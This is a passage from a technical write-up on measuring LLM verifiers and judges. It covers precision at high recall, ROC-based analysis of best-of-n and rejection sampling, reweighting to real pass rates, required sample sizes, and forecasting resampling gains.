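Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested three other ways to improve a judge. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for AI agents that use the command line. Like Wang and colleagues, they averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, instead of using the most likely score.

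| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| More levels on the scoring scale, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| More evaluations of each pair, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three separate criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. The gains in the table are not additive because the tests overlap.

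Much of the benefit of averaging again came from breaking ties, because an ordinary judge tied on 27% of the pairs. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The agent checked its new query against the original on the real database in one attempt but not in the other. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaging on a 20-point scale favored the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

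These are pairwise results, so they don't show whether the judge would accept fewer wrong answers when judging one at a time. The gains from repeated evaluation shrank as the number of evaluations grew, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to errors on harder examples that recur in every evaluation. Averaging K independent scores divides the variance by K but doesn't change a bias they all share.

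If a judge is biased strongly enough toward a wrong answer, repeating the evaluation and averaging the scores makes the result worse. Suppose a judge scores a wrong answer two points higher than the correct one on average, and the difference varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of four points. If the variation is normally distributed, the wrong answer will score higher in a single evaluation 69% of the time, and in the average of 16 evaluations 98% of the time.

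## How should precision at high recall be measured?

A strict threshold improves precision but also discards correct answers, and the pool of answers to a hard problem may contain only one or two correct ones. If a generator with a 1% pass rate writes 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is correct. A verifier with 90% recall accepts at least one correct candidate 59.5% of the time, while one with 30% recall does so only 26% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, even 30% recall is enough to accept a correct one 95% of the time.

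Low recall is a serious problem when the pool of candidates is fixed, but if the generator can keep sampling, it mostly means that the generator has to produce more candidates. For a fixed pool, the useful measure is precision at high recall, meaning the verifier's precision at a threshold that accepts most correct answers (for example, 90%). When sampling is unlimited, the useful measure is precision at the strictest thresholds.

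### ROC and precision-recall curves

The table shows the error rates and precision of an invented verifier at four thresholds, from lenient to strict.

| Recall | False positive rate | Recall divided by false positive rate | Precision at a 50% pass rate | Precision at a 1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30% | 3.3 | 77% | 3% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% | 15% |
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 98% | 38% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 99.7% | 75% |

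The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the verifier rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, shows that the share of correct answers in the test data affects the precision-recall curve but not the ROC curve. The invented verifier therefore has one ROC curve but a different precision-recall curve for each pass rate. At 100% recall, where the verifier accepts everything, precision equals the pass rate. At the strictest thresholds, precision can approach any value from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the highest scores go to correct answers.

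A judge that gives only a verdict has a single point on each curve. Developers can get more points by asking it for a score, or by running it several times and counting how often it accepts.

### The best threshold depends on the size of the pool

The next table shows results for the invented verifier on a problem with a 1% pass rate. In the first four rows, the system submits a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. The last row shows best-of-n, assuming the four thresholds separate all the verifier's distinct scores and the system breaks ties at random.

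| Method | Success with 10 samples | Success with 100 samples | Success with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with 98% recall | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Threshold with 90% recall | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| Threshold with 60% recall | 6% | 30% | 38% |
| Threshold with 30% recall | 3% | 25% | 74% |
| Best-of-n | 8% | 38% | 74% |

The best threshold accepts 90% of correct answers when there are 10 samples, 60% when there are 100 and 30% when there are 1,000. Iyengar found a similar pattern with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified. A planning method used labeled attempts to choose a threshold for each number of attempts. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring attempt did better than any fixed threshold.

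High recall is especially valuable when a more reliable check follows. At 90% recall, the hypothetical verifier accepts about six of 100 candidates, so an expert would examine about six answers instead of 100. At 30% recall, the expert would have nothing to examine 67% of the time.

### How the ROC curve determines accuracy

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-n on a single problem depends only on the pass rate and the verifier's ROC curve for that problem.

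Rejection sampling uses one point on the curve. If the system samples until the verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy is the verifier's precision at that threshold. The average number of samples it needs is

1 / (tp + f(1 − p)),

where t is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the pass rate. For the invented verifier at a 1% pass rate, this is 17 samples at 90% recall and 251 at 30% recall.

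A straight line from the origin to the chosen point has a slope of t/f, the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. As the threshold gets stricter, the point moves toward the origin, and the slope of the line approaches the slope of the curve there. If that slope is m, accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

The invented verifier has a slope of 300 at its strictest threshold. If it can't separate the answers above that threshold any further, its precision limit is 75% at a 1% pass rate. The limit is 100% if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, because a strict enough threshold then accepts only correct answers.

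Best-of-n uses the whole curve. Dorner and colleagues give its accuracy as

1 − (1 − p) n ∫₀¹ L(f)^(n − 1) df,

where L(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f)), and t(f) is the recall at false positive rate f.

The integral comes from calculating how often a wrong answer wins. Each of the n candidates is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a wrong candidate, f is the share of wrong answers that score higher than it does, and f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Any other candidate is wrong and scores lower with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), or is correct and scores lower with probability p(1 − t(f)). L(f) is the sum of these two probabilities. The wrong candidate wins if all n − 1 others score lower, which has probability L(f)^(n − 1). The integral averages this over f, and the factor n is there because any of the candidates could be the wrong winner.

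As n grows, L(f)^(n − 1) shrinks toward zero except where f is very small, so only the part of the curve near the origin matters. Best-of-n therefore has the same limit as rejection sampling.

Before they reach this limit, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples, provided that the ROC curve is concave (it never gets steeper from left to right). With the invented verifier, best-of-n with 100 samples is right 38% of the time. Rejection sampling would be right 45% of the time if it accepted about half of the answers between the two strictest thresholds, so that it also averaged 100 samples. This is compatible with the SWE-Bench result, where the number of attempts had a fixed maximum. Without a maximum, rejection sampling can stop early when it accepts an answer quickly and continue for longer when it doesn't. Its disadvantages are that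 the number of samples needed for any one problem is unpredictable and that the samples are harder to generate in parallel.

Dorner and colleagues checked their formulas on a small set of GSM8K questions, with 1,000 answers to each. Qwen3 and Llama models wrote the answers and scored them from 0 to 10. The formulas' predictions closely matched the simulated accuracy of both methods. But the researchers estimated each ROC curve from the same answers they used in the simulation. The test therefore confirms the formulas but doesn't show how accurately a curve from one set of answers would predict results on another.

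A verifier's false acceptances might limit the accuracy of a model trained with it, just as they limit the accuracy of rejection sampling. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a model gets a reward for each accepted answer, and the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks toward zero, the best possible trained model gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling.

### Why small trials can't predict large ones

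With few samples, accuracy depends mostly on the lenient end of the ROC curve, where the threshold removes only the lowest-scoring answers. This helps if those answers are wrong. With many samples, accuracy depends on which answers score highest, and the ROC curve can have a completely different shape at that end.

The table illustrates this with the best-of-n accuracy of two hypothetical verifiers at a 1% pass rate. Verifier A scores 1% of the wrong answers above every correct answer and the other 99% below every correct answer. Verifier B scores 60% of the correct answers above every wrong answer but can't distinguish the other 40% from wrong answers.

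| Samples | Coverage | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 24% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 100% | under 0.01% | 99.8% |

Verifier A is more accurate than Verifier B with 10 samples. As the number of samples grows, Verifier B's accuracy approaches 100%, while Verifier A's falls to zero because a large pool almost always contains one of the wrong answers that Verifier A scores highest.

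Dorner and colleagues prove that such a reversal can follow any set of early results. For any verifier whose best-of-n accuracy has a limit below 100%, other verifiers could have almost exactly the same accuracy up to any chosen number of samples, then approach 0% or 100% with more samples.

If the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as n grows, so it can't collapse to zero. Verifier A's curve isn't concave. Even with a concave curve, we can't tell from the early results whether accuracy will stop improving or continue toward 100%.

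Real results show milder differences. When Qwen3-1.7B generated answers to one GSM8K question, several verifiers had almost the same best-of-n accuracy with up to three samples, but their accuracies diverged with more. Across the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers with few samples but differently with more.

The proof applies to predictions made from accuracy alone. A developer who measures the curve near the origin can still predict the limit if there is enough data there.

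### Why the area under the curve can mislead

Researchers often summarize an ROC curve by the area under it, or AUC. AUC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Verifier A has an AUC of 99% and verifier B has an AUC of 80%, yet verifier B is far better with 1,000 samples.

The AUC does determine exactly how much best-of-n gains from a second sample. The formula from Dorner and colleagues simplifies to

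gain = p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1).

At a 1% pass rate, this is about 1.0 percentage point for verifier A and 0.6 points for verifier B. With more than two samples, the shape of the curve also matters.

The AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but most of that range is irrelevant on hard problems. At a 1% pass rate, a verifier with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of at most about 0.1% to be 90% precise. Rates that low make up a thousandth of the range, so improving recall at those rates can raise the AUC by at most 0.1 percentage points.

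Balanced accuracy has a related weakness because it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false positive rate. The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy also maximizes Youden's index, t − f, which *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* uses to analyze rejection sampling. The invented verifier from the start of this section has its highest balanced accuracy at 90% recall, whatever the pass rate. But at a 1% pass rate, its precision at that recall is only 15%.

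Error rates at specific thresholds are more informative. Bae reports them for reward models on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen process reward model | 15% | 54% |
| MATH-500 | InternLM2 Reward 7B | 2% | 7% |
| GPQA | ArmorRM | 3% | 5% |
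| GPQA | Qwen process reward model | 2% | 3% |

The Qwen model is useful on MATH-500, but it rejects most correct answers when the threshold lets through only 1% of wrong ones. On GPQA, at a 5% false positive rate, neither reward model did better than accepting answers at random. In every case, reaching 90% recall would require a much higher false positive rate.

### A measurement protocol

A useful test has to reproduce the conditions in which the verifier will work. It can proceed as follows:

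1. Sample answers from the generator that the system will use, with the same prompt and settings. A different generator can shift the verifier's scores, so a threshold that worked for one may fail for another.
2. Label the answers, and keep the problems that have no correct ones. The labels must wrongly pass a much smaller share of wrong answers than the pass rate, or many of the answers labeled correct will be wrong.
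3. Put the problems into bins by pass rate, such as 20–80%, 5–20%, 1–5% and under 1%. Use half of each problem's answers to choose its bin and the other half to test the verifier.
4. Divide the problems into a calibration set and a test set. On the calibration set, find the threshold that accepts 90% of correct answers, then apply it to the test set without changing it.
5. For each bin of the test set, report the number of problems, the number of correct answers, both error rates and the precision.
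6. If the test set has a different share of correct answers from the generator's real output, reweight the precision to the real pass rate.

Binning problems with one set of answers and measuring precision on another avoids a bias. If the same answers were used for both, the bin of problems with no correct answers would always have a precision of zero. Some of those problems would have correct answers in a fresh sample, and the verifier might accept them.

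The calibration and test sets should have no problems in common, because answers to the same problem often share mistakes. Bae chose each threshold on half of the problems but reported results on all of them. The measured false positive rates almost exactly matched the 1% and 5% targets, but they might have been further off if measured only on the other half.

Reporting recall for each bin is important because a verifier can meet a target of 90% over all answers with much lower recall on hard problems. Suppose the test set has 100 easy problems with a 50% pass rate and 100 hard ones with a 2% pass rate, and the generator writes 100 answers to each problem. There are then 5,000 correct answers to the easy problems and 200 to the hard ones. If the verifier accepts 91.2% of the correct answers to easy problems and 60% of those to hard problems, its overall recall is still 90%.

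A developer could set a separate threshold for each difficulty bin to restore 90% recall on hard problems. But the system would then need to estimate a new problem's difficulty without the correct answer, for example from the disagreement among a small model's answers, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### Reweighting to the real pass rate

Researchers often test verifiers on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, because labeling thousands of wrong answers to find a few correct ones is expensive. This makes precision look much too high, though it doesn't bias the error rates.

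Suppose a test has 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and the verifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It accepts 900 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 900/950, or about 95%.

If the generator's real pass rate is 2%, it writes 49 wrong answers for every correct one. Each wrong answer in the test therefore has to count 49 times. The 50 false acceptances become 2,450, and precision is

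900 / (900 + 2,450) = 27%.

More generally, if a share q of the test answers are correct and the real pass rate is p, each correct answer gets a weight of p/q and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − q). This gives the same precision as putting the two measured error rates into the precision formula.

Reweighting also magnifies random error. A verifier with an actual false positive rate of 5% will usually accept between about 36 and 64 of 1,000 independent wrong answers. Over that range, precision on the balanced test varies only from 93% to 96%, but precision at the real pass rate varies from 22% to 33%.

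The method works only if the wrong answers in the test are typical of those the generator writes. RM-Bench and JudgeBench-Pro include wrong answers that their developers rewrote to be more appealing, so their results can't be reweighted in this way. To predict the results of resampling, it's also better to calculate precision at each problem's own pass rate and then average those precisions, because the average pass rate of a wide bin can mislead.

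### How many answers are enough?

A verifier that accepts no wrong answers in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate is f, the chance that it accepts none of n independent wrong answers is (1 − f)^n, which is about 5% for f = 0.1% and n = 3,000. So if a verifier rejects all 3,000 wrong answers, its false positive rate is probably below about 0.1%. In general, when there are no false acceptances, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n.

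A test therefore needs at least 3,000 wrong answers to confirm that a verifier meets the 0.1% limit for a 1% pass rate. At a 0.1% pass rate, the limit is ten times lower, so the test needs 30,000. In practice it may need several times more, because even a good verifier will probably make a mistake. A verifier that accepts 0.05% of wrong answers, half the 0.1% limit, would reject all 3,000 only 22% of the time. If it accepts one, the test needs about 4,700 wrong answers to confirm that it meets the same limit.

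Recall estimates are uncertain on hard problems because few of the sampled answers are correct. At a 1% pass rate, 3,000 samples contain only about 30 correct answers. If the verifier accepts 27 of 30, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

The slope near the origin is harder still to measure on a single problem. With 1,000 answers and a 1% pass rate, only about ten answers are correct, and a false positive rate of 0.1% means accepting about one wrong answer. Developers can combine similar problems or assume a mathematical form for the distribution of scores, but the choice of form matters. When Iyengar predicted best-of-n results on SWE-Bench Verified, the predictions were about 5 points too high when based on the observed spread of extreme scores and about 7 points too low when based on a normal curve.

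### Answers to the same problem aren't independent

The 3/n limit assumes that each wrong answer tests the verifier independently. But if a generator often makes the same mistake on a problem, a verifier that misses it once will probably miss it again. Misses can be very uneven across problems, as in Iyengar's results for CodeContests, where the public tests accepted many wrong programs on a few problems and none on most.

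In the extreme case, a verifier accepts every wrong answer to 1% of problems and rejects every wrong answer to the rest, so its false positive rate is 1%. If a researcher tests it on 3,000 wrong answers to 30 problems, with 100 answers to each, there is a 74% chance that the sample includes none of the problems it fails on. The researcher would then see no false acceptances and conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, when it is actually 1%. With 3,000 wrong answers to 3,000 different problems, the researcher would almost certainly see some false acceptances.

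A standard approximation covers less extreme cases. If there are k answers to each problem, and the verifier's errors on two answers to the same problem have a correlation of r, then n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The table shows the limits for 3,000 wrong answers with no false acceptances and a correlation of 0.1.

| Problems | Answers per problem | Equivalent independent answers | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
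|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

For a fixed labeling budget, it's therefore better to use more problems and fewer answers to each. But developers need enough answers to each problem to estimate its pass rate. They could sample many answers to each problem, estimate its pass rate with a cheap automatic check, and have experts label only a few of the answers.

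Resampling by problem gives a more realistic range of uncertainty. If the test has 100 problems, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the answers to each problem it draws. It recalculates precision and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the range. To include uncertainty about the threshold, the program also has to resample the calibration problems and choose the threshold again each time.

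Whether we resample individual answers or whole problems can make a large difference. Suppose the 1,000 wrong answers in the reweighting example came from 100 problems, with ten each, and all 50 false acceptances came from five of those problems. Resampling answers would give a false positive rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%, while resampling problems would give a range of about 1% to 10%. With recall fixed at 90% and a 2% pass rate, precision could then be 22% to 33% if we resample answers, or 16% to 65% if we resample problems.

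Resampling fails if the test contains no false acceptances, because every new sample will also contain none and the range will have no width. A cautious upper limit is then 3 divided by the number of problems instead of the number of answers. For 30 problems, this is about 10%.

### Discrimination within problems and between them

A verifier can have a high AUC without being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones on any single problem. Suppose a test has one problem with a 90% pass rate and another with a 10% pass rate, with equal numbers of answers to each. The verifier gives every answer to the easy problem a score of 2 and every answer to the hard one a score of 1. Most correct answers come from the easy problem and most wrong answers from the hard one, so the AUC across all the answers is 90%, counting ties as half. Within each problem it is 50%, so best-of-n with this verifier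 would do no better than picking an answer at random.

Iyengar found a milder version of this effect on SWE-Bench Verified. A language model that scored software patches had an AUC of 0.79 across all patches, but 0.75 among patches for the same issue. The model's average score for an issue correlated at 0.59 with the agent's success rate on it, so part of the pooled AUC came from the model recognizing easy issues.

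Pooling can also make a verifier look worse. The invented reward model from earlier, which gave higher scores to all answers to a hard problem, has an AUC of 100% within each problem. But its pooled AUC is 35%, because most correct answers belonged to the easy problem and most wrong ones to the hard problem.

For best-of-n, researchers should measure discrimination within each problem and average the results, because the system only compares answers to the same problem. The pooled figure is more relevant when a system uses one threshold for all problems and can leave some unanswered. Recognizing hard problems then helps it avoid submitting answers that are probably wrong.

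The AUC within a problem can be computed only if the problem has both correct and wrong answers, so it leaves out problems that the generator never solved. In Bae's data, Llama-3-8B failed every attempt on 91% of the CodeContests problems. Any answer that a verifier accepts on those problems is a false acceptance, so researchers also need to report the verifier's false positive rate there.

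## Do verifier scores predict what resampling gains?

A developer can often tell which of several verifiers is best by measuring each one once, but a prediction from that measurement of how much accuracy will rise with more samples can be far off. The improvement may also matter little, because a majority vote among the samples, or the verifier's own answer to the problem, might be just as accurate.

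### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* proposes verifier gain, which is precision minus the generator's accuracy, as a forecast. It is the most that resampling until the verifier accepts an answer can add. On a single problem, the precision formula gives

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / s,

where p is the pass rate, t and f are the verifier's true and false positive rates, and s = tp + f(1 − p) is the share of all answers that it accepts. The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If two verifiers have the same difference between t and f, the one that accepts fewer answers has the larger gain.

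A more accurate verifier can have a smaller gain. In this invented example, a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 784 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Plain accuracy | 86% | 74% |
| Precision | 87% | 97% |
| Verifier gain | 7 points | 17 points |

Verifier A has the higher accuracy because most answers are correct and it accepts nearly all of them. But it also accepts more than half of the wrong answers, so resampling with it achieves little. Verifier B rejects 240 correct answers, which only means the system needs 1.7 samples per accepted answer instead of 1.1.

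This reasoning fails if the generator has only one attempt. A system that submitted only the answers verifier B accepted would be right 56% of the time, compared with 80% without a verifier. Iyengar's coding agent lost accuracy this way on SWE-Bench Verified, dropping from 32.5% to 25.1%, which implies that the verifier accepted only 77% of the correct patches. Verifier gain doesn't capture this loss because it measures improvement in the limit of many attempts.

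### A test on 144 pairs

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tests the forecast with 12 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three from each of four families. Each model verified answers from all 12, including itself, for a total of 144 generator-verifier pairs. The generator kept sampling until the verifier accepted an answer. If the verifier rejected all ten attempts, the system submitted the last one. The researchers averaged each pair's results over nine datasets and found that the measured improvement correlated considerably more strongly with verifier gain with ten attempts than with three.

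The reason is simple to derive for a single problem. Let P be the share of accepted answers that are correct and Q the share of rejected answers that are correct. The verifier rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, in which case the submitted answer is correct with probability Q instead of P. The system's accuracy is therefore

P − (1 − s)^N (P − Q).

The generator's own accuracy is p = sP + (1 − s)Q, so P − p = (1 − s)(P − Q). Subtracting p from the system's accuracy gives

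improvement = verifier gain × (1 − (1 − s)^(N − 1)).

The second factor is the share of the verifier gain that N attempts deliver.

| Share of answers accepted | Share of gain after 3 attempts | Share of gain after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 19% | 61% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

Three attempts achieve most of a lenient verifier's gain but very little of a strict one's, which weakens the correlation between verifier gain and improvement. On hard problems, even ten attempts can be far too few. At a 1% pass rate, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones has a verifier gain of 89 points, but it accepts only 1% of all answers, so ten attempts would raise accuracy by less than eight points.

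A strong correlation also doesn't show that the forecasts are the right size, because forecasts that were all double the actual gain would still correlate perfectly with it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* calculates precision over a whole dataset, which can greatly overstate the gain when problems differ in difficulty. For example, suppose half of the problems have a 50% pass rate, half have a 1% pass rate, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The forecast gain would be about 50 points, but unlimited resampling would add only about 24.

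Developers can avoid this error by calculating the gain for each problem and averaging the results, but this requires many labeled answers per problem. The original calculation needs only one round of verdicts and is probably good enough for ranking verifiers that check answers from the same generator.

### Do benchmark scores track best-of-n?

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n answers, so a measure based on a fixed threshold may not predict how well it works. Benchmarks that test how verifiers rank answers are closer to what best-of-n requires. Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlate with their best-of-16 results.

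The correlation across reward models is a good reason to use the benchmark to make a shortlist. But it doesn't show how many points any one reward model will add, and it may not hold for other tasks or other numbers of samples.

In Iyengar's results, how well Weaver's scores worked for choosing an answer depended on the task. On MATH-500, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score beat relying on judges' verdicts, but on GPQA it did worse than a single judgment. A developer who compared the two methods only on MATH-500 would therefore have chosen the worse one for GPQA.

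The number of samples matters too. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of verifier trained on the same solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. One was an outcome reward model that learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. The other learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to prefer the correct one. On GSM8K, the first made poor use of more than four candidates, while the second kept improving up to about 16. A test with only a few candidates could easily have missed most of this difference.

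### Measuring best-of-k directly

The surest way to learn how much best-of-n helps is to measure it. Hosseini and colleagues sample N answers once, with N larger than k, and calculate the average accuracy of the highest-scored answer over every possible group of k. This is less noisy than repeatedly sampling k answers and checking the one with the highest score, and it doesn't require k new answers for each repetition.

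To do this, they sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest. The answer in position i wins a group if the group contains it and the other k − 1 members all come from the N − i answers below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the answer wins C(N − i, k − 1) groups out of C(N, k). The estimate is therefore

best-of-k = [C(N − 1, k − 1)y₁ + C(N − 2, k − 1)y₂ + …] / C(N, k),

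where yᵢ is 1 if the answer in position i is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a generator writes five answers, and only those ranked second and fourth are correct. The five answers can form ten groups of two and ten groups of three.

| Position | Correct? | Groups of 2 it wins | Groups of 3 it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
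| 5 | No | 0 | 0 |

Correct answers win four of the ten groups of two, so the best-of-2 estimate is 40%, the same as picking an answer at random. They win three of the ten groups of three, so the best-of-3 estimate is 30%. With all five candidates, the estimate is 0% because the answer ranked first is wrong.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many fresh sets of N answers equals the true best-of-k accuracy, but it can be very noisy for a single problem. The answer the verifier scores highest is selected in a fraction k/N of all groups of k answers. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem to estimate best-of-64, so the top answer alone determined half of each problem's estimate, and the top three determined 88%. Averaging over a large benchmark removes most of this noise, but a researcher with only a few dozen hard problems would want N many times larger than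 k.

The formula also assumes that no two answers have the same score, which is often false for judges that give whole-number scores. If the first two answers in the example were tied, the best-of-2 estimate would be 40% or 50%, depending on which one the researcher listed first. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) gives a version that divides wins equally among tied answers, which makes the estimate 45%. The paper traces unbiased estimates of best-of-k accuracy back to Nakano and colleagues in 2021.

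### Forecasting from a small pilot

Direct measurement covers only as many samples as the developer has generated. Iyengar used a small labeled pilot, usually with 8 to 64 answers per problem, to estimate how pass rates and verifier errors vary across problems. He then used these estimates in the success formula to forecast results for much larger numbers of samples.

The main competing method was a power law, a simple curve that describes well how coverage grows. Iyengar fitted it to the pilot's results and extended it. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points.

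| Forecast | Most samples | Success formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, basic tests | About 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixed thresholds | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, highest score wins | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage only | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

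The success formula did better than the power law when the verifier accepted or rejected each answer, because false acceptances then make accuracy level off, while a power law fitted to the early results tends to keep rising. Forecasts that ignored the verifier were much worse. When Iyengar fitted the power law to coverage, which amounts to assuming a perfect verifier, the forecasts for real verifiers were off by 6 to 24 points.

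The advantage in the first row is large because the simulated verifier's errors follow the kind of distribution that Iyengar's method assumes. With real unit tests, the advantage was well under one point. Iyengar also reports the most suitable version of the method for each row. When a program chose between two versions using only the pilot, the error rose to 2.4 points for CodeContests and 3.5 for the SWE-Bench thresholds, still lower than the power law's.

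The power law forecast better when the system submitted the highest-scoring patch. The outcome of that selection depends on the extreme end of the score distribution, and a pilot with six attempts per issue contains very few extreme scores. The power law was also slightly better at forecasting coverage, which doesn't involve a verifier.

No forecasting method can correct for a pilot that doesn't represent the system in use. Iyengar forecast how many SWE-Bench Verified issues a pool of 175 coding agents would solve between them. When a small pilot contained only the oldest agents, every method forecast far too few, because later agents were much stronger.

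Forecasts can be several points off and still lead to good decisions. In another test, Iyengar used pilots on half of the problems to choose how to divide a fixed budget among generators, samples and verification. On the other half, the choices came within 0.8 points of the best option in hindsight. On MATH with a simulated verifier, the largest forecast error among the options averaged 11.1 points, but the options chosen using the forecasts were only about half a point less accurate than the best ones. Most of the error was shared by all the options, so it barely changed their order.

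Simple rules were less reliable, and each lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its answers.

### What a gain has to beat

Verifier gain compares the system with a single answer from the generator. A developer who draws many samples could also submit the most common answer, which requires no verifier. On MATH, this majority vote raises the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 27% to about 43%. A verifier that added ten points would reach only 37%, which is worse than majority vote.

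The developer could also ask the verifier to solve the problem itself and use that answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares both alternatives with best-of-n on multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight candidate answers to each question, and a second model watched the video and picked one. The paper defines the Selection Increment as the second model's accuracy when picking minus its accuracy when answering without seeing the candidates.

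On the 1,837 questions in Video-Holmes, a single answer was right 55.6% of the time and a majority vote was right 58.9% of the time. At least one of the eight answers to each question was right 78.8% of the time.

| Verifier | Answering alone | Picking a candidate | Selection Increment | Difference from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
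| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Phi-3.5-Vision benefited most from seeing the candidates, but only because it was so poor at answering alone. Its choices were right less often than random picks from the eight answers, which would have been right 55.6% of the time. A large Selection Increment therefore doesn't mean that a model is a good verifier.

The two stronger models beat the vote slightly. A verifier can output an answer that is not among the candidates, and ordinary scoring counts this as a success if the answer is right. When the researchers counted only answers chosen from the candidates and corrected for multiple comparisons, their strongest result against the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant.

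On TempCompass, another video benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 got 87.2% by picking from eight candidate answers, eight points above the vote. But it got about 88% by answering the questions itself, so a developer could have skipped generating the eight candidates. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the vote.

These are multiple-choice questions that the generator often answers correctly, but a majority vote is a much weaker baseline on hard problems. If the pass rate is 1%, the correct answer appears about once in 100 samples and loses to any wrong answer that appears twice. Voting also doesn't work for programs, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, or for proofs, because two correct ones rarely have the same text. In these cases, the verifier's own answer is the more important baseline. If the verifier solves 5% of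 a set of hard problems by itself, a system that uses it to pick from 100 samples should solve more than 5% of them.

### Certifying a whole curve

Researchers usually report best-of-n as a curve of accuracy against the number of samples, and developers use it to decide how many samples to draw. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a number of samples chosen in advance. If someone picks the best of 64 points on the curve, that point may be the best partly by luck. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore calculate a band that, with 95% probability, contains the true accuracy at every point from 1 to 64 samples.

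Their method visits every question in every round and compares the rounds in pairs. If the system is right on a question with probability q, two independent attempts differ in correctness with probability 2q(1 − q), so these differences show how much chance affects the results on each question. Questions that the system always gets right or always gets wrong produce no differences, so the band narrows quickly when there are many such questions. The method also stops drawing long sequences of samples once the band is narrow enough at the larger sample counts.

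Sarkar and Baichoo tested it on 100 MMLU-Pro questions with the model gpt-6-luna. The verifier score was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer, a rough measure of its confidence. They needed 79,133 answers on average to certify the curve to within about three percentage points, compared with 192,000 for a standard design with a fixed number of samples.

They also estimated the true curves from another 409,448 answers.

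| Method | 1 sample | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 73.6% | 96.0% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 78.7% |
| Best-of-n | 73.6% | 76.7% |

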